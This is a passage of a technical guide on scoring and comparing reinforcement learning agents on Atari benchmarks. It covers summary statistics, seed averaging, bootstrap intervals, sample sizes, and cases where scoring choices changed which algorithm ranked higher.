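- Toromanoff and colleagues sort games into five classes by the percentage of the human world record an agent reaches: failing (below 1%), poor (below 10%), medium (below 50%), fair (below 100%) and superhuman. The resulting histogram is a coarse profile with readable labels.
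- Lim and colleagues split the 26 games into 13 on which earlier agents did well and 13 on which they did badly. They combine the two means a and b as 2ab/(a + b), which is close to the smaller one when they differ a lot. For means of 1 and 10, the result is 1.8, while the ordinary average is 5.5.

Under this last measure, an agent cannot make up for failing on the hard half by excelling on the easy half. Lim and colleagues give the example of DIAMOND, whose overall mean of 1.46 was the best at the time. Its mean on the easy half was 21 times its mean on the hard half, where it came last among the agents they compared. But the split between easy and hard games depends on the results of four particular agents, and the formula makes sense only if both means are positive.

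### Probability of improvement

The **probability of improvement** estimates how likely algorithm X is to beat algorithm Y on a randomly chosen game. For each game, we calculate the share of pairs of runs, one from each algorithm, in which X scores higher, counting ties as half. With five runs per algorithm, there are 25 pairs per game. The probability of improvement is the average of these shares over games.

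Unlike percentiles and profiles, the probability of improvement compares algorithms within each game. In the three-game example, B's probability of improvement over A is only 1/3, even though B's profile is higher. Agarwal and colleagues applied the measure to published claims of progress on Procgen, a benchmark of 16 games with computer-generated levels. Several algorithms had only a 50% to 70% chance of beating the ones they were supposed to improve on, and UCB-DrAC had a 40% to 50% chance.

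The measure ignores the size of each win. An algorithm that is always 1% better gets the same value of 1 as one that is always twice as good. The measure may also fail to produce a ranking. For example, if a third algorithm, C, scores 2, 3 and 1 on the three games, then A beats B on two games, B beats C on two, and C beats A on two.

Each summary leaves out different information, so many recent papers report several. *From Observations to Events* (2026) gives the mean, median, IQM and optimality gap, along with a profile and probabilities of improvement.

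### Agent57 and the lowest percentiles

By 2020, the best agents had medians of about 20 times the human reference, but each still failed on several games. *Agent57* therefore emphasized the low percentiles. The table shows some of its results as percentages of the human reference. R2D2 is an agent that has memory and learns from many copies of a game at once. NGU adds a bonus reward for reaching unfamiliar situations, and Agent57 builds on NGU.

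| | Agent57 | NGU | R2D2 | MuZero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 4,766 | 3,422 | 4,622 | 5,662 |
| Median | 1,933 | 1,360 | 1,936 | 2,382 |
| 40th percentile | 1,091 | 610 | 1,176 | 1,173 |
| 30th percentile | 615 | 267 | 529 | 503 |
| 20th percentile | 325 | 226 | 215 | 171 |
| 10th percentile | 184 | 108 | 115 | 76 |
| 5th percentile | 117 | 64 | 50 | 0.03 |
| Games above human | 57 | 51 | 52 | 51 |
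| Capped mean | 100 | 95.1 | 94.3 | 89.9 |

MuZero has the highest mean and median, but its 5th percentile is almost zero. With linear interpolation, this means it did little or no better than random play on at least three games, including Venture. Agent57 is ahead of MuZero up to the 30th percentile and behind from the 40th on.

NGU and MuZero both beat the human reference on 51 games, but NGU came much closer to it on the games where it fell short. The count doesn't reflect this difference, while the capped mean partly does. To compute the capped mean, the researchers replaced scores above 100% with 100% and negative scores with 0 before averaging. If no score is negative, the capped mean equals 100% minus the optimality gap, so MuZero's gap is about 10% and Agent57's is 0.

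These are percentiles of best scores, unlike those in the QR-DQN figure. For the agents they trained themselves, the researchers averaged the curves from all seeds in each game and took the highest point of the average.

*Agent57* gives two reasons for studying the lowest-scoring games. In some, such as Montezuma's Revenge, Pitfall! and Private Eye, an agent may need to take hundreds of correct actions before its first positive reward, so it has to explore persistently. In others, the consequences of an action come much later. In Skiing, the agent learns only at the end of a run how much time it lost by missing gates. Higher scores in games like Breakout would not show whether an algorithm can handle either problem.

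Progress on these games was slow. Agent57 beat the human reference on 51 games within its first 5 billion frames, but needed 78 billion frames in Skiing, 390 times the standard training length. Once an agent beats the human reference even on the hardest games, the lowest percentiles become less informative, because some games have a maximum score only slightly above that reference. The best possible score in Skiing is −3,272, which normalises to only 1.08, and Pong's limit is 1.18. Agent57's 5th percentile of 1.17 may therefore partly reflect these score limits rather than weak play.

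Low percentiles also compare algorithms on their own worst games, which can differ between algorithms. *Agent57* avoids this by using a fixed "challenging set" of ten games, which includes all the games named above except Breakout. The mean over a fixed set can still depend heavily on one game. In *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options*, Lintunen and Machado (2026) tested their agent Wayfarer on these ten games for 200 million frames. Wayfarer learns skills that last many steps, such as climbing down a ladder, and chooses among them as it would among single actions.

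Its mean was 0.54, its IQM 0.65 and its median 0.69. This reverses the usual order on Atari, because a few very low scores pull the mean down and no huge scores pull it up. DreamerV3, an agent that learns partly from imagined play, had a higher mean, partly because of an exceptional score in Beam Rider. Neither agent achieved a positive score in Pitfall!, nor did Rainbow or IQN. Six years after Agent57, the hardest games are therefore still difficult for agents that train for the standard 200 million frames.

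## Combining seeds and showing uncertainty

With several runs per game, researchers have to combine the seeds to get a single number or curve, and when they combine them affects the result. With three or five runs per game, the result is also uncertain, because repeating the experiment with new seeds would give a different one.

### The order of averaging

Suppose an algorithm has these normalised scores on three games, with three seeds each:

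| | Seed 1 | Seed 2 | Seed 3 | Mean over seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game A | 0 | 0 | 3 | 1.0 |
| Game B | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Game C | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Median over games | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.8 | |

There are several reasonable ways to get a typical score from these nine runs:

- Average the seeds in each game, then take the median of 1.0, 0.8 and 0.5. The result is 0.8.
- Take the median over games for each seed, then average the three medians. The result is 0.6.
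- Pool all nine runs and take their median, which is 0.5.
- Pool all nine runs and take the IQM. This drops the two lowest and two highest runs and averages the other five, which gives 0.62.

The plain mean avoids the problem. It is 0.77 in any order, as long as every game has the same number of runs.

The median of the seed means describes the middle game after each game's runs are averaged. The mean of the per-seed medians estimates the median that a researcher with only one run per game should expect. However, it depends on which runs share a seed number, even though seed 1 in one game is unrelated to seed 1 in another. For example, if three games with two seeds each have scores of (0, 1), (0, 1) and (0.2, 0.2), the per-seed medians are 0 and 1, and their mean is 0.5. If the two runs of the second game swap numbers, both medians become 0.2, and so does their mean.

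The order of averaging over seeds and taking the maximum also matters. If one run scores 0, 10 and 0 at three points in training and another scores 0, 0 and 10, each run peaks at 10, so the mean of the peaks is 10. The average curve is 0, 5 and 5, so its peak is 5. The mean of the peaks is the right measure for someone who will keep the best checkpoint of each run, and the peak of the mean is right for someone who will stop all runs at the same frame. The peak of the mean also has less selection bias, because averaging over seeds reduces the noise before the maximum is taken. For 200 equally good checkpoints, averaging over five seeds first lowers the expected excess from 2.75s to 2.75s/√5, or 1.23s.

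### Runs that succeed or fail

Dabney and colleagues made their percentile figure by averaging the training scores of three seeds in each game and then taking percentiles over the games. Because of this averaging, the figure doesn't show whether a game's three runs scored similarly.

For example, one algorithm might score 0.5 in every run of a game, while another scores 1.5 in a third of its runs and 0 in the rest. Both average 0.5 in the long run, although the second never scores 0.5. With only three seeds, the second algorithm's average also depends largely on luck. It has a 30% chance of being 0, a 44% chance of being 0.5, and a 26% chance of being 1 or more, so the game could end up near the bottom of the sorted list or well above the middle.

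Patterson and colleagues found such a split when they trained 1,000 DQN agents on Mountain Car. The mean final return was about −425, but the most likely result was about −450, and a smaller group of agents reached about −250. Averaging also hid fluctuations, as it did for TD3. In a set of 50 runs, the median agent's learning curve fluctuated much more than the average curve.

When runs either succeed or fail, the share of successful runs is more informative than their mean score. This share needs a suitable interval, because a bootstrap interval (explained below) has zero width if every run succeeded. *Temporal-Causal Inference for Reinforcement Learning via Automata Learning* (2026) uses the Wilson interval, a standard formula for proportions. If all 50 seeds succeed, it gives a range of 92.9% to 100% for the probability that a new seed will succeed. If there are only three seeds and all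 succeed, the range is 44% to 100%.

### Why medians and percentiles are biased

Averaging noisy scores does not introduce bias, because errors in both directions cancel in the long run, but sorting them to find a median can. In the example above, suppose each run of game A has a one-in-three chance of scoring 3 and otherwise scores 0, while game B always scores 0.8 and game C always scores 0.5. Game A's true average is 1.0, so the true median across the three games is 0.8. The table shows the median that an experiment would find on average.

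| Seeds per game | Expected median of the seed means |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 |
| 3 | 0.71 |
| 10 | 0.73 |
| 100 | 0.795 |
| Unlimited | 0.80 |

The result is too low because noise in game A can lower the median but not raise it. If A's average is 2 instead of 1, B is still the middle game and the median stays at 0.8, but if A's average is 0, C becomes the middle game and the median drops to 0.5. A noisy game with a true score below the median would make the result too high. The direction of the bias depends on which games are noisy, so it can differ between two algorithms tested on the same games.

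The direction of the bias is more predictable for percentiles far from the median. The highest of several noisy scores is too high on average, as with the best checkpoint, and the lowest is too low. Percentiles near the ends tend to behave similarly, because noise spreads the scores out. If true scores have a standard deviation of b across games, and the errors in the seed means have a standard deviation of e, the observed scores have a standard deviation of √(b² + e²).

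Suppose the true scores are normally distributed over many games, with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of b = 0.4. The true 10th and 90th percentiles are then 0.49 and 1.51. If three seeds per game leave an error of e = 0.3, the observed percentiles are about 0.36 and 1.64. With twelve seeds, the error halves and the observed 10th percentile rises to 0.45. An algorithm tested with fewer seeds can therefore look worse at the 10th percentile and better at the 90th, even if its true scores are the same. On Atari, the effect at the low end may be weaker, since in some of the hardest games every run scores close to zero.

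A performance profile avoids this bias if it counts runs rather than games. Agarwal and colleagues point out that the fraction of runs above a threshold is an unbiased estimate at every threshold, while the fraction of games whose average is above it is not. However, the profile based on runs describes variation between seeds as well, so it doesn't approach the profile of game averages as seeds are added.

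### An experiment with 100 runs per game

To find out how much this matters in practice, Agarwal and colleagues trained six algorithms or variants 100 times on each of the 26 games of Atari 100k. They trained one of them, DER, a version of Rainbow adapted to short training, another 100 times per game to get a more accurate reference. The 18,200 runs took between 2,400 and 3,600 GPU days. Each run's score was its average over 100 episodes after training. To imitate smaller experiments, the researchers repeatedly drew small sets of runs from the 100 and computed the summary for each set.

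The clearest bias was in SPR, an algorithm that learns partly by predicting its own future representations of the game. Its expected median differed by 0.03 between 5 and 100 runs. SPR's average improvement over DrQ with standard exploration settings was 0.08, so the bias was about 36% of that improvement (calculated from unrounded figures). The size and direction of the bias varied strongly between algorithms, so it does not cancel out when comparing two medians.

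The medians also varied widely between sets of runs. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that reliable medians on this benchmark need about 50 to 100 runs, more than the 20 or 30 that many researchers had assumed would be enough. They also compared SPR's scores with artificial ones, made by raising SPR's scores by a fixed percentage. Using medians, they needed 25 runs per game to reliably detect a 25% improvement and 100 runs to detect a 10% improvement.

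The IQM's expected value changed much less with the number of runs than the median's. For SPR, it differed by 0.006 between 3 and 100 runs, compared with 0.05 for the median. One reason is that the IQM averages half of the runs, while the median depends only on the two middle games.

The IQM does not estimate the median, even when it is precise, and its precision comes partly from ignoring extreme runs. Patterson and colleagues therefore object to using it on a single task. On nearly every task they tested, DQN occasionally failed completely. In Cliff World, a few agents learned to jump off the cliff every time, and the IQM would leave them out. Patterson and colleagues consider the IQM more useful across many games, where it is meant to limit the influence of very easy and very hard ones.

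The figure of 50 to 100 runs applies to the median on 26 games with short training. Full-length training may be more or less variable, and using 57 games provides more data for the same number of seeds. But nobody is likely to repeat the experiment at full length soon, because it would take over 20,000 GPU days per algorithm.

### The stratified bootstrap

Since most researchers can't afford that many runs, Agarwal and colleagues recommend showing how uncertain a summary is. Their method is the stratified bootstrap, which treats the existing runs as a stand-in for all the runs that might have happened. For one algorithm with N runs on each game, it works as follows:

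1. In each game, draw N runs at random from that game's N runs. The same run can come up more than once.
2. Compute the summary from the drawn runs, exactly as for the original data.
3. Repeat both steps many times. Agarwal and colleagues use 50,000 repetitions for single numbers and 2,000 for the bands around curves.
4. Sort the results. The 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles are the ends of the 95% interval.

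"Stratified" means each game's runs are resampled separately, so every game keeps its weight. If the draws came from one pool of all runs, some resamples would contain eight runs of Pong and none of Venture, and the interval would mix differences between games with differences between seeds.

**For a percentile curve**, step 1 draws whole runs, each with its full learning curve. Step 2 averages the drawn curves in each game, then takes the chosen percentile over games at every point in training. Each repetition produces one percentile curve, and the band covers the middle 95% of these curves at each point. The band is pointwise, so it has a 95% chance of containing the true value at any one point but a lower chance of containing the whole true curve. Drawing whole runs keeps each run's scores together, so the same procedure can also give an interval for the curve's peak or the area under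 it.

Outer percentiles need extra care because resampling adds noise to seed means that are already noisy. In the earlier example with three seeds, the true 10th percentile was 0.49 and the observed one was 0.36. The bootstrap values would centre on about 0.29, so the interval would be even further off than the observed percentile. Agarwal and colleagues compared four ways of turning bootstrap results into an interval and found that taking percentiles directly, as in step 4, worked best. However, they tested only medians and IQMs, so the result may not hold for the 10th percentile of seed means.

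To estimate the difference between two algorithms, we resample the runs of both in each repetition, compute both summaries and subtract one from the other. This gives an interval for the difference itself, which is better than checking whether two separate intervals overlap. For example, if two algorithms score 0.50 and 0.64, each with a margin of 0.08, their intervals overlap between 0.56 and 0.58. But if the errors are independent and roughly normal, the margin for the difference is 0.08 × √2, or about 0.11, so its interval runs from 0.03 to 0.25 and excludes zero.

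Two algorithms may differ in performance even when the interval for their difference includes zero. With five runs per game, Agarwal and colleagues put the gain in median score from DrQ to SPR between −0.09 and 0.18, which is compatible with a moderate loss or a large gain. In another comparison, 5 to 15 runs were too few to establish that SPR beat DER, but more runs showed that it did.

If two algorithms are equal on all 57 games and each game gets its own 95% interval for the difference between them, about three of the intervals will exclude zero by chance, falsely suggesting a difference. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) therefore recommends a correction for multiple comparisons, such as the Bonferroni method, which widens each interval according to the number of comparisons.

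### Intervals from three runs

A 95% interval should contain the true value in 95% of repeated experiments. The actual percentage is called its coverage, and bootstrap intervals computed from very few runs have coverage below 95%.

In a single game with three runs, the chance that all three draws pick the lowest run is 1 in 27, or 3.7%. This is more than 2.5%, so the lower end of the "95%" interval is the lowest run. By the same reasoning, the upper end is the highest run. The interval therefore misses the true mean whenever all three runs fall on the same side of it. If scores are spread symmetrically around the mean, this happens with probability 2 × (1/2)³, or 25%, so the interval's coverage is 75%.

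Combining many games helps, but the bootstrap interval is still too narrow. Resampled averages vary less than averages of new runs would, because the resampled runs can't differ from each other more than the original runs did. For a mean over many games with N runs each, the interval is √((N − 1)/N) times the correct width.

| Runs per game | Width compared with the correct interval | Approximate coverage of a "95%" interval |
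|---|---|---|
| 3 | 82% | 89% |
| 5 | 89% | 92% |
| 10 | 95% | 94% |

Agarwal and colleagues used their 200 runs of DER to measure the coverage of intervals for medians, means and IQMs. They found that intervals from three runs were too narrow, and that 5 to 10 runs per game brought the coverage close to 95%. With only three runs, a researcher could ask for a 98.4% interval to get about 95% coverage for the mean. Intervals for single games needed at least 20 to 30 runs, and in many games even 30 were not enough.

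More bootstrap repetitions can't make up for too few runs. *Reinforcement Learning with Discrete Diffusion Policies for Combinatorial Action Spaces* uses 50,000 repetitions with three runs per game. That many repetitions make the ends of the interval stable, but the interval is probably still too narrow.

*How Much, Then Where* (2026), which trains language models for tasks with many steps, bootstraps the difference between two methods from three seeds in each of three environments, and notes that the coverage is only approximate. All three intervals exclude zero, but each is weak evidence on its own. If a method wins with all three seeds, every resampled average of the differences is positive, so the interval excludes zero, and a method with no real advantage would win all three by luck one time in eight. The paper puts more weight on the new method winning all nine comparisons, which would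 happen by luck one time in 512 if the comparisons were independent.

Jordan, Chandak and colleagues (2020) consider even ten runs far too few and recommend 1,000 to 10,000 per task. In *Evaluating the Performance of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, they repeated a whole comparison of four algorithms 1,000 times at each of several sample sizes. The bootstrap intervals should have failed in at most 5% of the repetitions, but they failed in 11.2% with 10 runs, 9.2% with 30 and 8.4% with 100.

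Their experiment was harder than the one on Atari 100k. They chose hyperparameters at random for every run, which makes results vary much more, and the weights in their summary also depended on the data. Their tasks were small enough to run thousands of times, whereas 1,000 runs per game on Atari would take more than 200,000 GPU days, or about 550 years on a single GPU. The results still show that a bootstrap interval can be unreliable even with many more than ten runs if the runs vary a lot.

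### Resampling games as well as runs

The stratified bootstrap keeps the set of games fixed, so its interval shows how much the result might change with new seeds on the same games. Resampling the games too shows how much the result might change with a different set of similar games, and usually gives much wider intervals.

For example, suppose the standard deviation is 2 for true scores across games and 0.4 for runs of the same game. With 57 games and five seeds, the standard error of the mean is 0.4/√285, or about 0.02, if only the runs vary, and about 0.27 if the games vary too. More seeds would reduce the smaller error but hardly affect the larger one.

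Agarwal and colleagues suggest resampling games when there are only one or two runs per game, as with the MuZero results they had. The resulting interval reflects uncertainty about the choice of games, so it can't replace the missing interval for new seeds. It is also unclear what population the 57 games represent, since nobody drew them at random from a larger set. When researchers compare two algorithms this way, they should draw one set of games per repetition and use it for both. Otherwise, one algorithm may get easier games.

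The same issue arises within a run. Episodes from one trained agent share a network, so 100 episodes from each of three agents are not 300 independent results. *How Much, Then Where* therefore draws seeds first and then test tasks within each seed. *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2026), on agents that operate ordinary software, draws scenarios first and then repeated attempts at each one. It warns that resampling only the attempts greatly understates the uncertainty.

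### Why a fixed seed does not reproduce a run

Agarwal and colleagues tested how far runs with the same seed diverge by training DER 100 times per game and then repeating every run with its original seed. The two sets of scores were only weakly correlated. The seeds do not fix the order in which a GPU adds numbers in parallel, and different orders cause different rounding errors. A tiny difference can change one action, which changes the data the agent learns from.

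This also limits the benefit of pairing runs by seed. *Temporal-Causal Inference for Reinforcement Learning via Automata Learning* starts run i of every variant from the same random state and averages the 50 differences between matching runs. If matching runs have correlation ρ, pairing multiplies the variance of the difference by 1 − ρ. Pairing therefore barely reduces the variance when ρ is close to zero, as the DER results suggest it is for Atari.

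In some settings, a training run can be repeated exactly. In *GzDRL* (2026), a robot simulator built to be deterministic, five training runs with the same seed produced learning curves that coincided, while five runs with different seeds diverged widely. Repeating a run exactly helps with finding bugs, but it doesn't show how the algorithm performs with other seeds. Having everyone use the same fixed seeds would not solve this either, since some algorithms may happen to do better with those seeds.

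### How many runs are enough

The number of runs depends on the size of the difference that researchers want to detect. If runs have a standard deviation of σ, a common formula for the number of runs per algorithm is

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ²/d² ≈ 15.7 × σ²/d².

With this many runs, an experiment has about an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of d at the usual 5% level. *What Broke & Why* gives 16 seeds for detecting a gain of 5 percentage points and about 100 for a gain of 2, which matches the formula if σ is about 5 points. The guide stresses that σ must measure the variation between separate runs, not between checkpoints of a single run.

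When scores are averaged over many games, the errors in different games partly cancel. Suppose runs have a standard deviation of 0.2 in every game and two algorithms differ by 0.1. Detecting that difference in one game takes 63 runs per algorithm, while detecting it in the mean over 57 games takes only about two per game. A benchmark with five seeds can therefore give good evidence about the overall mean but almost none about individual games. In practice, a few games with very large normalised scores can make the overall mean much noisier than in this example.

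Researchers also have to estimate σ, and a few runs may give a poor estimate. In *CRAX* (2026), a benchmark for agents that must respect safety limits, the margin of the 95% interval fell from about 90% of the mean at two seeds to 40% at three and 22% at five. But on two of the eight tasks, the interval was narrower with three seeds than with 20, because the first three runs happened to agree.

Rare failures are especially easy to miss. In the study by Patterson and colleagues, about 5% of DQN runs on the PuddleWorld task did very badly. The chance that a sample of ten runs includes none of these failures is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. The average is then too high and the interval too narrow, and resampling can't correct this because all ten runs were good. About 20 runs were enough for accurate bootstrap intervals in this case.

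Current papers often use many seeds when training takes little compute and few when it takes a lot. *Stackelberg Coupling of Online Representation Learning and Reinforcement Learning* (Martinez, Lu and colleagues, 2025) used 30 seeds on MinAtar, a set of small games modelled on Atari, but five on the full-size games of Atari-5. The paper reports that its method beat the baseline in two of the five full-size games and statistically matched it in the other three. With five seeds, a statistical match means only that the experiment found no clear difference.

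### What to show

A figure should give the number of runs behind each curve and define the shaded band, because the same five scores can produce very different bands. For example, five runs that end at 40, 50, 55, 60 and 95 have a mean of 60 and a standard deviation of 20.9. The last column shows the results for 20 runs with the same mean and standard deviation.

| Band | With 5 runs | With 20 runs |
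|---|---|---|
| Mean ± one standard deviation | 39 to 81 | 39 to 81 |
| Mean ± one standard error | 51 to 69 | 55 to 65 |
| 95% interval for the mean (Student's t) | 34 to 86 | 50 to 70 |

The standard deviation measures how much runs differ, and it does not shrink as researchers add runs. The standard error and the 95% interval measure how precisely the runs estimate the mean, and both shrink. The standard error gives the narrowest band, but with five normally distributed scores that band contains the true mean only 63% of the time. The 95% t interval adjusts for small samples by multiplying the standard error by 2.78 for five runs and 4.30 for three. It assumes that the scores are roughly normal, which is hard to check with so few runs.

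In their plots of individual games, Dabney and colleagues used bands showing the standard deviation over three seeds. Such bands are very uncertain because, with three normally distributed scores, the true standard deviation could plausibly be anywhere from half to six times the measured one.

A tolerance interval shows how a new run might turn out. Patterson and colleagues define it as a range that contains a chosen share of all possible runs, such as 90%, with a chosen level of confidence. Estimating it without assumptions about the shape of the distribution takes many runs. Even the range from the lowest run to the highest takes 46 runs to contain 90% of future runs with 95% confidence.

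With three or five runs, it is often best to plot every run as a thin line or a dot, so the reader can see whether one run failed or all of them improved. For 57 games, these plots fit better in an appendix, with the scores of all runs in a downloadable file.

Differences between dots can come from chance rather than training. Clary and colleagues found cases where all ten trained agents had similar score distributions, so averaging a few episodes per agent would have made them look different by chance. In Space Invaders, however, the scores had two peaks only when they combined the agents. They advise testing each agent for many more episodes, which helps to tell the two cases apart.

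Fluctuation between checkpoints can also look like variation between seeds. In *Temporal-Causal Inference for Reinforcement Learning via Automata Learning*, a typical DQN run's scores had a standard deviation of 5 to 21 points over the last 20 checkpoints, depending on the variant and task. Scoring the same DQN runs by their final checkpoints instead of smoothed averages widened the spread across seeds.

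## How these choices change which algorithm looks better

The clearest evidence that scoring choices matter comes from cases where two algorithms swap ranks. In the best of these cases, researchers changed one scoring choice and kept the same training runs. In others, the runs or the code also changed, which makes it harder to tell what caused the swap.

### Average over training or final score

In *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017) introduced PPO, which limits how far each update can change the policy. On 49 Atari games, they compared it with A2C, a simpler algorithm, and with ACER, which also learns from stored experience. They ran each algorithm three times on each game and counted wins in two ways.

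| Score | PPO wins | ACER wins | A2C wins | Ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average over all of training | 30 | 18 | 1 | 0 |
| Average over the last 100 episodes | 19 | 28 | 1 | 1 |

PPO wins more games when scores are averaged over all of training, but ACER wins more when they are averaged over the end of training. In at least 11 games, PPO led on the first score but not on the second. Both scores average training episodes over a window the researchers fixed in advance, rather than using the best checkpoint, so only the window differs.

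Schulman and colleagues note that the first score favours fast learning and the second favours final performance. A simple model shows how the two can disagree. Suppose an algorithm's score rises in a straight line from 0 to a level L during a fraction r of training, then stays there. Its final score is L, and its average over training is

L × (1 − r/2).

If scores rise linearly from zero and then stay flat, a fast algorithm that reaches 100 after a tenth of training averages 95, and a slow one that reaches 110 after six tenths averages 77. The slow algorithm scores 10% higher at the end but 19% lower on average. If training lasted four times as long and the algorithms learned at the same speed, the averages would be 98.75 and 101.75, and the slow algorithm would lead on both scores. A ranking by average score therefore depends on how long training lasts, even if both algorithms have stopped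 improving.

The win counts are weak evidence that either algorithm is better overall. If PPO and ACER were equally likely to win each game, a split at least as uneven as 30 to 18 would occur about 11% of the time, and one at least as uneven as 28 to 19 about 24% of the time. Schulman and colleagues conclude that PPO is much simpler than ACER and performs similarly on Atari. Both rows of the table are consistent with similar performance.

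### Maximum or final score: CURL and DER

CURL is an algorithm for the short Atari 100k benchmark that learns, among other things, to match different crops of the same image. Its published median score was higher than that of its baseline, DER, the version of Rainbow adapted to short training. But CURL's published score was the highest of ten evaluations during training. When Agarwal and colleagues scored DER the same way, its results were far above those published for CURL.

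The experiment with 100 runs per game, which did not score by a maximum, strongly supported DER as the better algorithm, so the scoring rule had affected the results more than the choice of algorithm had.

Picking the best of ten equally good evaluations would, through luck alone, raise the score by an average of about 1.54 times the standard error of one evaluation. The published CURL results came from 20 runs, more than in most papers on this benchmark, but more runs don't remove this bias.

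Reporting the maximum score distorts a comparison most when researchers do it for only one of the algorithms. If they report the best of ten evaluations for both, part of the upward bias cancels, although the noisier algorithm still gains more.

### The best of eight settings: SUNRISE

SUNRISE trains several networks as an ensemble. Its published Atari 100k scores were also maximums, but over hyperparameter settings instead of checkpoints. For each game, the researchers tried eight settings with three runs each and reported the best setting's result.

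Agarwal and colleagues imitated this procedure for DER, which was also SUNRISE's baseline, using a dummy hyperparameter that has no effect on training. Its eight settings were therefore eight groups of runs of the same algorithm, and any gain from choosing the best group was luck. This gain accounted for a large part of SUNRISE's published improvement over DER.

If scores are normally distributed with standard deviation σ between runs of the same game, the average of three runs has a standard error of σ/√3. The highest of eight such averages is expected to be too high by 1.42 standard errors, or 0.82σ. Since this happens in every game, the mean over all 26 games is also expected to be too high by 0.82σ if σ is the same in each game.

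Choosing one setting for all 26 games would do much less harm. The researchers would then compare averages over 78 runs, each with a standard error of σ/√78, and the best of the eight averages would be too high by only 0.16σ. Both procedures use the same number of settings and runs, but choosing a setting separately for each game makes the bias about five times larger, because each of the 26 choices is based on only three runs per setting.

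Some of SUNRISE's gain may also come from settings that really suit particular games. To find out, researchers would have to give DER eight real settings per game as well, then retrain with the chosen settings on new seeds.

### Mean, median and counts: the QR-DQN table

Dabney and colleagues published four summaries of the best-agent scores on 57 games, so their table shows what happens when only the summary changes. The dueling network estimates the value of a situation separately from the advantage of each action. C51 predicts probabilities for a fixed set of possible total rewards. QR-DQN has two versions, QR-DQN-0 and QR-DQN-1, and the second uses a smoothed training loss.

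| Algorithm | Mean (%) | Median (%) | Games above human | Games above DQN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QR-DQN-1 | 915 | 211 | 41 | 54 |
| QR-DQN-0 | 881 | 199 | 38 | 52 |
| C51 | 701 | 178 | 40 | 50 |
| Prioritised replay with dueling network | 592 | 172 | 39 | 44 |
| Prioritised replay | 434 | 124 | 39 | 48 |
| Dueling network | 373 | 151 | 37 | 50 |
| Double DQN | 307 | 118 | 33 | 43 |
| DQN | 228 | 79 | 24 | – |

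Prioritised replay has a higher mean score than the dueling network, 434% to 373%, but a lower median, 124% to 151%. Its 61-point lead on the mean amounts to 3,477 points over 57 games, and one game with a low human reference could account for all of it. Prioritised replay also scores above the human reference in two more games than the dueling network does, but above DQN in two fewer.

The combination of prioritised replay and the dueling network has a higher mean and median than either method alone, but it beats DQN in only 44 games, compared with 48 for prioritised replay and 50 for the dueling network. As evidence that the combination is a safe replacement for DQN, the game counts in the last column are less favourable than the mean and median.

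QR-DQN-0 has a higher mean and median than C51, but it is above the human reference in 38 games, compared with 40 for C51. At a threshold of 185%, which is between the two medians, QR-DQN-0 has at least 29 games above and C51 at most 28. Their performance profiles must therefore cross, with C51 slightly ahead around human level and QR-DQN-0 ahead in the upper part of the range. The two-game difference at human level is small, though, and the table has no intervals. A few games with scores close to 100% could have ended up on either side of the threshold by chance.

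A single task can also pull a mean down. When Schulman and colleagues tested versions of PPO on seven simulated robot tasks, they rescaled each task so that random behaviour scored 0 and the best result scored 1. The version with no limit on policy changes averaged −0.39, while the other ten averaged between 0.62 and 0.82. Its average was negative because it did far worse than random behaviour on one task, HalfCheetah. If it had averaged 0.5 on the other six tasks, its HalfCheetah score would have been −5.7. The mean shows that this version can fail badly, but not how it usually performs.

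### IQN and Rainbow at 200 million frames

The profiles of IQN and Rainbow also cross in a comparison by Agarwal and colleagues, which uses end-of-training scores on 55 games with sticky actions. Rainbow is ahead up to twice the human score, so it has the smaller optimality gap. IQN is ahead at higher scores, which the mean weights much more heavily.

Several other agents also ranked differently under the median, the IQM and the optimality gap. Newer algorithms tended to look better on the median and IQM than on the optimality gap. Agarwal and colleagues take this to mean that newer algorithms improved the typical score but seem to do worse in games where agents are still below human level.

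The name "Rainbow" also refers to more than one algorithm. Agarwal and colleagues used the version from the Dopamine framework, which leaves out three of the original's components: double DQN, the dueling network and exploration by adding noise to the network. The original results came from single runs without sticky actions. The result of a comparison with "Rainbow" can therefore depend on which version the researchers used.

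### IQM or probability of improvement: a case from 2026

*SUN* compares exploration methods in which an agent chooses goals and travels to them. The main version scores each possible goal by multiplying how easily the agent can reach it by how rarely the agent has been there. Another version adds the two instead. Both drop a goal when the agent seems to be getting further from it. Of two other versions, one reconsiders the goal at every step and the other keeps it for a whole episode.

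The table shows how evenly each version spread its visits over the available space, based on 20 seeds per environment. The probabilities of improvement are relative to AdaGoal and DISCOVER, which also choose goals, and to random exploration.

| Version | IQM | Against AdaGoal | Against DISCOVER | Against random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product | 0.891 | 0.84 | 0.86 | 0.90 |
| Sum | 0.889 | 0.69 | 0.73 | 0.84 |
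| Product, new choice at every step | 0.888 | 0.76 | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Product, one choice per episode | 0.882 | 0.74 | 0.78 | 0.89 |

The version that adds the two numbers comes second by IQM and last by probability of improvement against each rival. The IQM leaves out the weakest quarter of the runs, so it excludes many of the runs where this version did badly, while the probability of improvement includes every run. Its second place is also uncertain, because the 95% interval for its IQM, 0.886 to 0.893, includes the IQMs of the versions ranked first and third.

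In the same experiment, AdaGoal clearly leads DISCOVER on one summary but roughly ties with it on another. AdaGoal's IQM for the share of the space visited is 0.787 and DISCOVER's is 0.742, with intervals well apart. Yet the probability that an AdaGoal run beats a DISCOVER run in the same environment is 0.51. Since the two win about equally often, AdaGoal's higher IQM must come from winning by larger margins.

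### The same algorithms in new runs

In the 2017 table, QR-DQN-1's median was 33 points higher than C51's. Lhéritier and Bondoux calculated the same statistic from the DQN Zoo files, also under the best-agent protocol, and found that QR-DQN-1 no longer led.

| Algorithm | Median in the 2017 table (%) | Median from DQN Zoo runs (%) |
|---|---|---|
| DQN | 79 | 85 |
| C51 | 178 | 183 |
| QR-DQN-1 | 211 | 182 |

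DQN and C51 changed by about 5 points, while QR-DQN-1 fell by 29. The code and the random seeds both changed, and the human reference values may differ slightly, so we can't tell from these figures which caused the fall. The median over 57 games is also just the score of the middle-ranked game, so changes in a few games near the middle could be enough to produce a fall of this size.

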